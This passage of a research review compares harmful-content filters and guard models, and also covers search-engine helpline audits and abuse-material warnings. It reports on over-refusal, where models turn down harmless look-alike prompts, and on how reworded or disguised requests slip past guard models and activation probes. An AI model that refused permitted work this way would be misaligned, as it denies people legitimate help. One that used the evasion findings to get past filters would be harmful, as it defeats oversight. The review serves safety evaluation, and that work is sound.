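*Deep learning for detecting inappropriate content in text*, published by Microsoft, also reports that neural networks did significantly better than pattern-based filters on real search queries and conversations.

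*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports a precision of only 60% for keyword detection, but it used the keywords to classify models' answers, so the figure does not belong in this comparison. Keywords may do worse on answers than on requests, because an answer that refuses a request can repeat the request's dangerous words.

### Why scores do not transfer

Llama Guard's results show how much a filter's score depends on the test. It caught 97% of plain harmful requests in Fomin's study, while a later version caught about 63% in BELLS. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that three Llama Guard models caught between 4.5% and 22% of harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks. The studies differed in their requests, labels and instructions, as well as in the versions they tested.

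A probe can score higher when its training data resembles the test data. Fomin measured this effect with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. A probe trained and tested on the same datasets ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the one left out, the figure dropped to 91.2%.

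The probe had probably learned to recognise the datasets as well as the harm. Six datasets contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so a prompt's format could indicate its label. Another classifier, using the same internal activations, identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. The gap also appeared on a dataset in which half the prompts were harmful, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

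Majhi and colleagues found the same effect. Gemma-2B had an F1 of 0.795 on the five unfamiliar collections, and 0.997 when its training data included prompts from them.

Young compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The model with the best overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects the models had been trained on some of the public prompts. The new prompts were also subtler, and many presented a harmful request as business or research, so earlier exposure to the public prompts cannot explain the whole gap.

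*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a dataset in which 50.9% of the prompts are harmful, an unrealistically high share. The balance was meant to prevent misleading accuracy figures, but it inflates precision. All 15,000 harmless prompts come from one collection, AlpacaEval, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise that collection's style.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports tests of five classifiers on data in which only 3.7% of prompt-answer pairs are harmful. The harmful share was increased to 20% for training, but the paper reports precision and coverage at the original rate.

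**Disputed labels.** In BELLS, every filter caught fewer than half of the harmful requests in the "expert advice" category. Lakera Guard caught 43%, GPT-4 30% and DeepSeek V3 3%. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 caught nearly all the requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their low rates on expert advice probably reflect a different standard of harm from the one used for the labels, rather than poor comprehension of the requests.

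The filters in Artificial Analysis' test also used different definitions of "unsafe". NVIDIA's instructions for one of its models list profanity, political misinformation and unauthorised advice as unsafe. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lists none of these and treats anything unlisted as safe. A filter can therefore follow its instructions and still be marked wrong. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise existing benchmarks for inventing risk categories instead of basing them on established safety policies.

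In BELLS, Mistral Large caught more plain harmful requests than DeepSeek V3 but had 15 times DeepSeek's false-positive rate. This does not show which model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because a different instruction might have lowered DeepSeek's threshold and made it flag more of both. Fomin found that one model's coverage of attacks hidden in documents or other data ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instruction, and its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

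A combined score can hide the choice of threshold. The BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter to each of two kinds of coverage. A filter that never flagged anything would therefore score 0.5, and LLM Guard scored 0.7 even though it missed almost every plain harmful request.

Ranking filters by coverage alone is misleading, since a filter that flagged everything would come first. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 models on 79,331 samples and treats coverage as the critical measure. A Qwen model with four billion parameters had the highest coverage, at 84%, ahead of models three to five times its size. Without its false-positive rate, this result does not show that it was the better filter.

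### Which ranking holds up

The most reliable result is that learned classifiers catch more harmful requests than keyword lists when people use words that the list's compilers did not expect. Researchers found this with image prompts, spoken requests and search queries, using different classifiers and labels. The Amazon and Microsoft studies used real requests, so the result cannot be explained by test sets in which half the requests are harmful. The Amazon classifiers also flagged far more requests while staying above 90% precision, so looser thresholds alone do not explain it either. A keyword list can still match or slightly beat a classifier when requests contain the listed words, as one did in one of Liu and colleagues' tests.

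The evidence for ranking larger language models above classifiers that count words is weaker. The two performed almost equally on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the larger models caught many more harmful prompts but also raised many more false alarms. That test included only 100 harmless prompts, too few for a precise comparison. BELLS suggests that large general models do better than specialised products, but it tested only five products fully and did not test any of the developers' private filters.

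Rankings of the leading guard models are not reliable enough to guide a purchase. It is also unclear whether profiles or classifiers work better, because the result in the export-control study changed with the embedding model. An operator choosing between two such filters would learn more by testing both on a sample of its own traffic, labelled under its own policy, with thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate.

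## Tests with reworded and look-alike requests

A filter can do well on a fixed set of requests by learning which words usually accompany harm. Researchers check for this by rewriting harmful requests in unfamiliar wording to see whether the filter misses them. They also write harmless requests that contain words common in harmful ones, to see whether the filter flags them by mistake.

Suppose that a school's homework assistant has a filter to stop pupils from cheating, and that it correctly flags "How can I cheat in tomorrow's spelling test?" Each design changes that request differently:

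| Design | Changed request | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same harm, different words | How do I get full marks in tomorrow's spelling test without learning any of the words? | Flag |
| Same words, no harm | How can I stop pupils who want to cheat in tomorrow's spelling test? | Let through |

A filter that relies on the word "cheat" gets both changed requests wrong. Both tests are needed, because a filter that flags everything passes the test with reworded requests, and a filter that flags nothing passes the test with look-alikes.

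### Harmful requests in new wording

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested several kinds of filter on the same reworded requests. Their test set contained 1,712 harmful requests and 536 harmless ones. About 39% of the harmful requests had only ordinary changes of style, and the rest were deliberately disguised.

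The simplest filter was a word-frequency classifier, which weights each word and two-word phrase. Two others used embeddings of the request, and a fourth was Llama Guard 3. The researchers also tested probes and other internal readers, which use a model's activations, on 15 open models. One reader, Latent Guard (unrelated to the image-prompt filter of the same name), compares a request's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples.

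On requests similar to the training data, every filter ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 96% of the time. To compare them on the reworded requests, the researchers needed a common false-alarm rate. They took it from the models' own behaviour, since each model refused some of the harmless requests, typically 4.5%. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, and then counted the harmful requests it caught. These are the typical results, with the internal readers applied at the end of the request:

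| Filter | Harmful request ranked above harmless one | Harmful requests caught at the matched rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word-frequency classifier | 75% | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard (internal) | 65% | 24.1% |
| Linear probe (internal) | 81% | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
| Embeddings, linear classifier | 79% | 32.7% |
| Embeddings, small neural network | 81% | 34.9% |
| Neural-network probe (internal) | 81% | 36.0% |
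| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 39.5% |
| Jev | 90% | 66.8% |

The word-frequency classifier caught the fewest harmful requests, but the internal readers did little better than classifiers that used an ordinary embedding of the text. Jev did much better than the rest. It is a separate commercial service, and its maker has not published its size or training data, so the result does not show which feature of its design helped.

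Matching the false-alarm rate matters because any filter can catch more by flagging more. A filter that flagged 35% of all requests at random would catch about 35% of the harmful ones, more than most of the filters in the table caught. When the researchers set the thresholds on ordinary harmless requests instead, a probe caught between 72% and 79% of the disguised harmful requests that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of them.

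Latent Guard caught more, 43.9%, when it read the activations just before the model's reply instead of at the end of the request. By then, the activations partly reflect what the model is about to do. To separate this from a judgement of the request's harmfulness, Mishra and colleagues compared scores on requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that measured only harmfulness would be about the same for both models, but the scores taken just before the reply tended to follow each model's own decision.

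A reader of this kind is a poor independent check because it tends to miss the harmful requests that the model answers. At the matched rate, it caught 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and 18% of those it answered. Even the 18% is partly an artefact, because the researchers identified refusals by looking for stock phrases and so counted refusals in other words as answers. A check of 135 supposed answers to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help.

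When harmful requests were given only ordinary rewording, the models refused about 65% of them, and most of the internal readers applied at the end of the request caught between 30% and 62%. Ordinary rewording lowered Latent Guard's ranking score by 8 percentage points when it was trained on 100 examples of each class, but by only 2 points when it was trained on 2,000. Sensitivity to wording also affects people who are not trying to evade anything, including searchers who don't see Google's helpline box because of the words they chose. Deliberate evasion lowered detection further, and none of the filters stopped it reliably.

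The exact ranking of the filters is uncertain. Only about 24 wrongly flagged requests determined each model's threshold, so a few unusual requests could shift the results. Llama Guard 3 may also have seen some of the public test requests in training.

### XSTest, OR-Bench and their successors

XSTest was the first dedicated test for look-alike requests. OR-Bench applied the same idea to 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), OR-Bench also has a subset that is still hard for strong models and a set of harmful prompts to expose models that answer everything.

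OR-Bench's creators tested 32 models and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship between the two kinds of error among 21 open models, many of them older. Four of their results on OR-Bench show how much models vary:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given unsafe answers |
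|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did well on both types of error and Airavata did badly on both, although Llama and DeepSeek seem to show a trade-off between the two. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises harm.

By 2026, the older tests had become too easy to show differences between the best models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six current models and found the classic look-alike tests "close to saturated". The filter in front of Claude Opus 5, one of the six, blocked 794 prompts, 517 of them apparently by mistake, since they were labelled harmless. This does not measure the filter's precision on ordinary traffic, because 77% of all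 the test prompts were harmless and many of those were look-alikes.

Recent guard models also do well on XSTest and differ very little from one another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.0% for its guard model and 4.8% for Arbiter, a difference of two questions out of the 250 safe ones.

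Look-alikes can still reveal problems that ordinary harmless requests do not. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks but increased the model's refusals on XSTest by about 8 and 16 percentage points. A classifier that read only the prompt caused no such increase.

New look-alikes can also be much harder than the old ones. *SelfGuard* (2026) introduces a filter for requests that combine text and images, and tests it on 218 new harmless requests with alarming wording. The filter wrongly flagged 18% of these, while the comparison filters flagged between 45% and 82%. The new filter flagged only 4% of harmless requests whose text and image did not match well, so alarming wording was the bigger problem.

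Other successors focus on one profession. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task stays the same within each set, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from a microbe under strict legal controls. The researchers checked that neither length nor technical vocabulary revealed the risk level.

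Across nineteen models, refusal rates for these requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing the high-risk requests while answering the ordinary ones, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling the two groups apart, and no better at detecting the high-risk requests.

The risk labels depend on the target, not the user's intent, so a refusal at the highest level is not always correct. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have good reasons to work on a controlled microbe. Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the company's whole service rather than to the models alone, so the figures may include blocks by separate filters.

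### Harmless requests on the same topic

Many XSTest questions use a dangerous word in an unrelated sense. A filter can learn to recognise that sense and still wrongly block legitimate requests about dangerous topics. For example, a security analyst who asks how a piece of malware works uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran tests with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for help with harm and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them all by hand.

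He trained probes on five models, using openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. The probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions. On the main set of 70 pairs, with the same thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. They had apparently learned to detect dangerous topics, a flaw that XSTest largely fails to reveal.

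The probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. They can still be poor filters, because a filter handles one request at a time and needs the same threshold for all of them. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 6 and 5 in one pair, and 4 and 3 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 4 also flags the harmless one that scored 5. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%.

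Probes trained in other ways made the opposite mistake and missed many harmful requests. They caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, while wrongly flagging at most 21% of the harmless ones. Two word-frequency classifiers also failed. On the broad test, they ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about 98% of the time. On the matched pairs, they did so only 54% and 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

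Training on matched pairs solved most of the problem. New classifiers that read the activations of three of the models had average error rates between 4% and 11% on pairs they had not been trained on. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the requests, but the original probes had not learned to use it from their training examples.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, had a similar result with AI agents, which can use tools such as web search. They tested classifiers meant to flag harmful requests that would lead an agent to open a web page. In the first test, the harmless requests were versions of the harmful ones with both the dangerous topic and the harmful action removed. A probe and a word-frequency classifier both ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at least 97% of the time. But the test was too easy, because a classifier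 could pass it just by recognising dangerous topics.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write 296 harmless requests for help with protection, education, fact-checking or countering harmful messages, on the same topics as the harmful requests. With its original threshold, the probe wrongly flagged between 91% and 100% of them, depending on the model. With the threshold raised to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught between 19% and 86% of the harmful requests.

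After retraining with the new harmless requests, the probe and the word-frequency classifier caught between 98.4% and 100% of the harmful ones at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Nawal and colleagues caution that this does not make the classifiers ready for use. A model generated the harmless requests, all the requests followed fixed templates, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model.

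The word-frequency classifier's success is another reason for caution. If word counts can separate the two groups, the harmless requests probably contain telltale words, perhaps about preventing harm or checking facts. Real users may not state their good intentions so clearly. Schwarz's matched pairs may have the same weakness, since word-frequency classifiers also did well on them after retraining.

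Some developers now train filters on matched pairs from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual classifier whose training data pairs each harmful category with harmless requests on the same topic and, where possible, in the same vocabulary. The classifier therefore can't use the shared words to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But every harmless request ends by stating that the answer must not contain practical details of how to do harm, and the classifier could learn to look for that statement instead.

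### How much single words still matter

Learned classifiers and safety-trained models process the whole request, but one word can still change the result. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this effect on refusals by eight open models.

One test used harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models had refused. Replacing one influential word in each prompt with a synonym that had no association with harm reduced refusals by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. Since the requests still meant the same thing, some of the original refusals must have depended on the word itself.

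Adding a single word made models refuse more often. The researchers took 20 harmless prompts that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused and added an unrelated sexual, abusive or violent word to the end. This raised refusals by 37 percentage points more than adding a neutral word did. In a test of all eight models, one added word raised refusals by between 10 and 49 percentage points, but those prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the extra refusals were not false alarms.

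When a model refuses a harmless prompt with an added word, it may have misunderstood the request rather than reacted to the word alone. In 99% of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. A person might also wonder what the writer meant by a recipe request that ended with a violent word. The synonym test is better evidence of false alarms because its prompts still read naturally.

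Zhang and colleagues then built what they call a "fear" lexicon. For each of 71,583 words, they measured how far adding it to a prompt moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations in a direction associated with refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the largest effects. "Bomb" ranked lower, in the 97th percentile with one set of prompts and the 70th with another. The researchers made smaller-scale measurements for the other models, and in all eight, a word's position in the ranking helped predict how much it would raise refusals of new prompts.

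The lists varied considerably between models, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight, so an operator can't assume that one model's list will suit another. A test that uses more of a model's trigger words will also make that model look more cautious, which can distort comparisons between tests.

These experiments tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and did not test separate filters, but filters make similar errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a trained classifier that wrongly flagged figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". Its developers argue that some of its other apparent false alarms were reasonable, because the prompts were labeled harmless but mentioned things like covert poisoning and planned theft.

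Names of groups of people can trigger refusals, just as violent words can. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in one of Al Hasan and Biswas' tests. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who simply wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

Training on look-alikes can reduce these errors but may create others. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using only 236 harmless requests. These were ordinary instructions in which a model had replaced one or two words with violent or criminal ones, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". At those thresholds, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class, including many look-alikes, caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the models' own refusals did. But the probes also flagged at least 59% of another group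 of harmless requests, which were written in the elaborate style of disguised harmful ones.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Nawal et al. and Zhang et al. used only English requests, so their error rates may not apply to other languages. The export-control study included only a very small test in a second language.

False alarms can be hard to measure in languages other than English. OR-Bench's tool for detecting refusals recognises only English phrases, so it could count a refusal in French as an answer. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) adds French and German phrases, taken from what models write in those languages rather than from translations. The paper describes needless refusals in European languages with moderate amounts of training data as underexplored.

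That study also found that the small models it tested refused more often when the prompt said the request had legal authority. It cites a similar result in cybersecurity, where stating that the user had permission increased refusals. The added context may contain more words associated with crime, even though it makes the request more legitimate.

A filter that reads each message separately can also miss harm that is clear only from the whole conversation, and GLiGuard makes this mistake. The homework assistant's filter would make the same mistake if a pupil wrote that a test was tomorrow and then asked, in a new message, how to hide a small piece of paper in a sleeve, because the second message alone could be about a magic trick.

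Earlier messages can also make a model refuse more often. Jordan tested nine current models on 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. The request came either first or after the model had answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The harmless exchange made all nine models less likely to comply, by 4 to 35 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.8% to 41.0%.

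All 60 requests were of one kind, so other requests may not show the same pattern. But most of the tests in this section present each request alone, and a model can refuse the same words at a very different rate later in a conversation.

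## Outside audits of search engines

Researchers testing a filter in a laboratory can run it on any request and read its score. A search engine runs its filter on its own computers, so outsiders see only the results page. They can still test the filter by entering searches and recording whether a helpline or warning appears.

### How to test a hidden filter

Three communication researchers, Mario Haim, Florian Arendt and Sebastian Scherr, have audited Google's suicide-prevention box several times since 2015. They use scripted users, which are programs that open Google in a browser, type a search and check the page for the box. The program picks each search at random from one of three fixed lists. The first contains harmful searches, which ask about ways to die, the second contains help-seeking searches, such as how to overcome suicidal thoughts, and the third contains words unrelated to suicide.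 The display rate is the share of searches that bring up the box.

The programs ran on rented servers in the country under test, or connected through it, so that Google treated them as local users. Later versions also typed slowly, paused and scrolled like a person. They started every search in a fresh browser with no history, so earlier searches could not affect the results.

In *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*, Arendt, Haim and Scherr sent German-language searches from four countries in 2019. The suicide-prevention box appeared in Belgium on only one day, when a supposedly Belgian connection accidentally switched back to its real location in Frankfurt. This showed that location affected whether Google displayed the box.

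A display rate measures coverage only for the phrases on the list. If the box always appears for nine of ten phrases and never for the tenth, the display rate is 90%, even if most people in a crisis type the tenth.

The audits provide little evidence about false alarms. The box never appeared for unrelated words such as "tractor", but only a very poor filter would fail that test. A search for the film *Suicide Squad* would be a harder test because it is a look-alike request.

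### How often Google's box appeared

*Abyss or Shelter?* (Haim, Arendt and Scherr, 2017) reports the first audit, which took place in Germany in February 2015. It used 1,200 scripted users, each making about 19 searches over a week. The box appeared for 11% of help-seeking searches and 25% of harmful ones. Among users who also clicked on the top result, it appeared for 31% of harmful searches.

These users kept their cookies between searches, and whether the box appeared seemed to depend on the user. Users who saw it after their first search saw it after every later one, and the rest never saw it. The wording of the searches did not explain the difference, because every phrase that brought up the box for one user failed to do so for at least nine others. The researchers suggested that Google might be choosing users at random, but Google did not reply to their questions.

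The published figures do not quite fit this account, because the researchers counted 86 users who always saw the box, while the display rates imply about 156. The percentages are therefore better treated as evidence that the box was rare in Germany than as exact rates.

Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, extended the test to 11 countries in July 2017, with almost 1.2 million searches. Scherr, Arendt and Haim, in *Algorithms without frontiers?*, repeated it in March 2021 and added six countries. These are the results for eight countries, with most of the 2021 figures calculated from the published changes:

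| Country | Harmful searches, 2017 | Harmful searches, 2021 | Help-seeking searches, 2017 | Help-seeking searches, 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 92% | 100% | 61% | 68% |
| United Kingdom | 92% | 100% | 64% | about 68% |
| Japan | 36% | 92% | 0% | 34% |
| Germany | 22% | 90% | 13% | 76% |
| South Korea | 20% | 92% | 0% | 54% |
| Brazil | 20% | 27% | 0% | 41% |
| India (Hindi) | 11% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
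| Canada (English) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 68% |

Coverage improved greatly in Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. But in most countries, people who asked for help were still less likely to see the box than people who asked about ways to die.

The scripts never detected the box in Sweden in 2021, although Sweden was among the 14 countries where Google originally offered it. Google may have withdrawn it there, or the scripts may have missed it.

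Much of the difference between countries came from the language of the search. In Singapore in 2017, the box appeared for 92% of harmful searches in English and none in Mandarin. In India, the figures were 91% in English, 10% in Hindi and zero in Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers. In a second round of tests in 2021, the rate for English was 100% in both countries, but it was 13% for Hindi and still zero for Telugu and Mandarin.

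Spanish speakers in the United States did better on harmful searches, with a rate of 94%, but their rate for help-seeking searches was only 25%, compared with 68% in English. In Canada, French searches did almost as well as English ones. A keyword list could produce this pattern, because someone has to compile the list for each language. So could a classifier trained mostly on English.

**Sudden changes.** A display rate from a single week can also be misleading. The box appeared for 69% of help-seeking searches in English from Canada in mid-March 2021, but for only 37% between 30 March and 5 April. The rates in Singapore and India fell by similar amounts, while the American rate did not change.

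Scherr and colleagues concluded from the later week that Americans were more likely to see the box than people in other English-speaking countries. Two weeks earlier, the rates in the United States, Canada, Singapore and India had been almost the same. Either Google changed something in late March or the two tests differed in a way the study does not describe.

### What happened when a search contained an extra word

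The April 2019 test of German-language searches focused mainly on celebrities. Suicides can rise after news of a celebrity's suicide, so searches about such a death are an obvious place to show a helpline. Arendt and colleagues searched for the names of seven well-known people who had died by suicide, with and without the word "suicide".

When the German word for "suicide" was the whole search, the box appeared 53% of the time in Germany and 50% of the time in Switzerland. It did not appear for any of the 55,307 searches that also contained a celebrity's name.

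The researchers thought the simplest explanation was a keyword list that required an exact match. This would explain why adding a name to the search removed the box, but not why the single word brought up the box only about half the time. A list on its own gives the same result for the same search every time, so something else must also have affected the decision, perhaps a rule that showed the box to only some users.

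Haim, Scherr and Arendt, in *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*, ran a similar test in the United States in late 2019. They sent 216,000 searches from four states, some with a drug's name or an unrelated word added to a harmful phrase:

| Search | Display rate |
|---|---:|
| Harmful phrase alone | 99.7% |
| Harmful phrase and an unrelated word | 52.4% |
| Harmful phrase and the name of a drug | 24.6% |
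| Name of a drug alone | 0% |

A simple keyword list would not produce these results. If the filter had required the whole search to match an entry, adding any word would have reduced the rate to zero. If it had matched the harmful phrase anywhere in the search, the rate would have stayed at 99.7%. Google may have used exact matching for some phrases and looser matching for others, or combined a list with a learned classifier.

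The rate also varied by drug, from zero to 91%. Two drugs accounted for two-thirds of the searches in that group, but the average would have been similar without them, at about 27%.

Adding the name of a drug to a harmful search made a helpline much less likely to appear, even though someone who adds it may be closer to acting on the thought. Filters show the same weakness in laboratory tests that use reworded harmful requests, but here one extra word was enough, and the person adding it had no reason to evade a filter.

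### A second team and a different list

In *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues tested Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in March 2021. They wrote ten searches, translated them into Spanish and ran both versions from the United States. Some of the searches came from research on people who later went to hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

Google showed a hotline for 11 of its 20 searches, Bing for seven and DuckDuckGo for two. Across the three engines, 16 of the 30 English searches produced a hotline, but only four of the 30 Spanish ones did. One search that expressed hopelessness without mentioning suicide or a method produced no hotline on any engine in either language.

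Scherr and colleagues tested Google in the same country and month as the Stanford-led test, but got very different results. They found a display rate of 94% for harmful searches in Spanish. In the Stanford-led test, Google could have shown a hotline for at most four of the ten Spanish searches, because only four produced one on any engine.

The choice of phrases probably explains most of this gap. Many phrases in the larger audits mention suicide openly, while six of the ten in the smaller one ask about a particular method. Searches about a particular method were 36 percentage points less likely to produce a hotline than general searches. An audit that uses obvious phrases can therefore find almost complete coverage while the filter misses many searches by people in danger.

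Borge and colleagues also read the first 20 results for each search, and judged a result harmful if the page encouraged suicide or discussed ways to do it. They found that 22% of Bing's results were harmful, compared with 19% of DuckDuckGo's and 7% of Google's. On Bing and DuckDuckGo, Spanish searches led to fewer harmful pages than English ones, even though Spanish speakers saw fewer hotlines.

In 2022, Google announced a plan to use the language model MUM to address this weakness. MUM could also reduce any dependence on a separate list for each language. But the latest of these audits ended in April 2021, so they cover only the system Google had before MUM and cannot show whether the gaps for Hindi, drug names or indirect wording remain. Another team could check this fairly easily, because Haim, Arendt and Scherr published their scripts and search lists.

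### Whether seeing a helpline changes what people do

Showing the box to the right person matters only if the box helps them. The auditors argue that high display rates are likely to save lives and that a false alarm does almost no harm. They base the first claim partly on Google's 2010 report that calls to the US hotline rose by 9% after the company introduced the box. The report did not include the exact period or a comparison with what would have happened without the box.

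Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, looked for an effect of these notices in ten months of Bing searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and in records from a browser toolbar that covered both Bing and Google. At the time, Google showed helpline notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers could therefore compare Google users in Hong Kong and Taiwan with Bing users there, who were not shown the notices.

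The researchers found no significant difference. In Taiwan, 76% of Google users and 80% of Bing users made further searches related to suicide. In Hong Kong, the figures were 75% and 70%. The notices were not linked to more searches for help or about methods, and the researchers recommended keeping them.

Clicking on a notice also made little difference. Among people who clicked, 38.6% later searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click.

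This is weak evidence that the notices fail. A person who sees a phone number can call it without clicking on anything or searching again, and the study had no record of calls. Users of Bing and Google may also differ in ways that affect what they search for.

One statistical model estimated how the notice changed the chance that a user would click on a search result. The estimate was 9.3 with a standard error of 34, so the model could barely detect an effect, and the true effect could have been large in either direction. The standard error was probably this large because Bing showed the notice in only two of the four places, and the model could not separate the effect of the notice from differences between the places.

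The study did find that people who saw a larger share of pages discouraging suicide among their ordinary results were more likely to search for help later. This was also a correlation, but it suggests that search engines should pay attention to the ranking of pages as well as to the box above the results.

### Warnings about child sexual abuse material

Unlike a helpline box, a warning about illegal material is meant to stop people from searching for it again, so researchers can look for an effect in later searches.

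In 2013, Google and Microsoft changed how their search engines responded to searches for child sexual abuse material. Google said it had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 searches and would show warnings above the results for 13,000 of them. *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) found that web searches for this material fell by 67% over the following year. There was no comparable fall on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not taken similar steps.

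The comparison with Yandex makes it less likely that interest declined everywhere. It cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the blocked results, because both changes came at about the same time. Some people may also have moved to other services or switched to search terms that the researchers did not count.

A later project tested warnings on a pornography site. Since February 2021, Pornhub has shown a warning to users in the United Kingdom whose searches suggest an interest in sexual images of children. In March 2022, the site added a chatbot, reThink, which directed these users to an anonymous support service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity. The trigger is a constantly updated list of more than 28,000 banned terms in several languages, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation*.

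Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, examined the records up to August 2023. Fewer than 0.2% of sessions on the site triggered the warning, but this still meant millions of warnings. The number of searches that triggered it fell significantly during the project. Most sessions that triggered it did so only once, and users who saw it more than once tended to move on to other kinds of search.

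Far fewer people asked for help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to these responses:

| Response | Number | Roughly one in |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asked the chatbot about the support service | 1,656 | 1,700 |
| Clicked through to the service's website | 490 | 5,700 |
| Called or chatted with the service | 68 | 41,000 |

The last column understates how many people responded, because one person could see the chatbot many times. The 68 contacts came from 46 people. The partners' records also disagreed, and one set showed only 2.2 million displays. Even so, the project seems to have discouraged many more searches than it produced requests for help.

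The researchers had no data from before the warning began, so it is uncertain how much of the fall it caused. Searches might already have been falling. Users could also have learned which words triggered the warning and avoided them, which would lower the count even if they made as many attempts. Any additions to the list would have raised the count, since a longer list catches more searches. Unlike Steel's study, the reThink evaluation had no comparison with another search engine.

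The chatbot's effect is even harder to measure because it was added a year after the warning, and between May and August 2023 the project changed the wording twice and switched the chatbot off for four weeks. Some of the recorded conversations went badly, and Scanlan and colleagues recommended a chatbot that responded better to what people typed and could pass them to a human adviser.

OpenAI announced similar warnings for ChatGPT in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), they explain the consequences of seeking abusive material. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, though specialist support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer pauses, account closure or a report to the authorities. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation was among the organisations that advised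 OpenAI.

A false alarm is worse for the user here than on a search engine, where the person can ignore the warning and keep searching. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes a similar measure. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

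OpenAI is better placed than the reThink researchers to find out whether its warnings work, because it can follow accounts instead of browser sessions and could compare behaviour before and after the warnings began. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that other developers show warnings and block keywords related to abuse material.

### Broad and narrow rules in Chinese search engines

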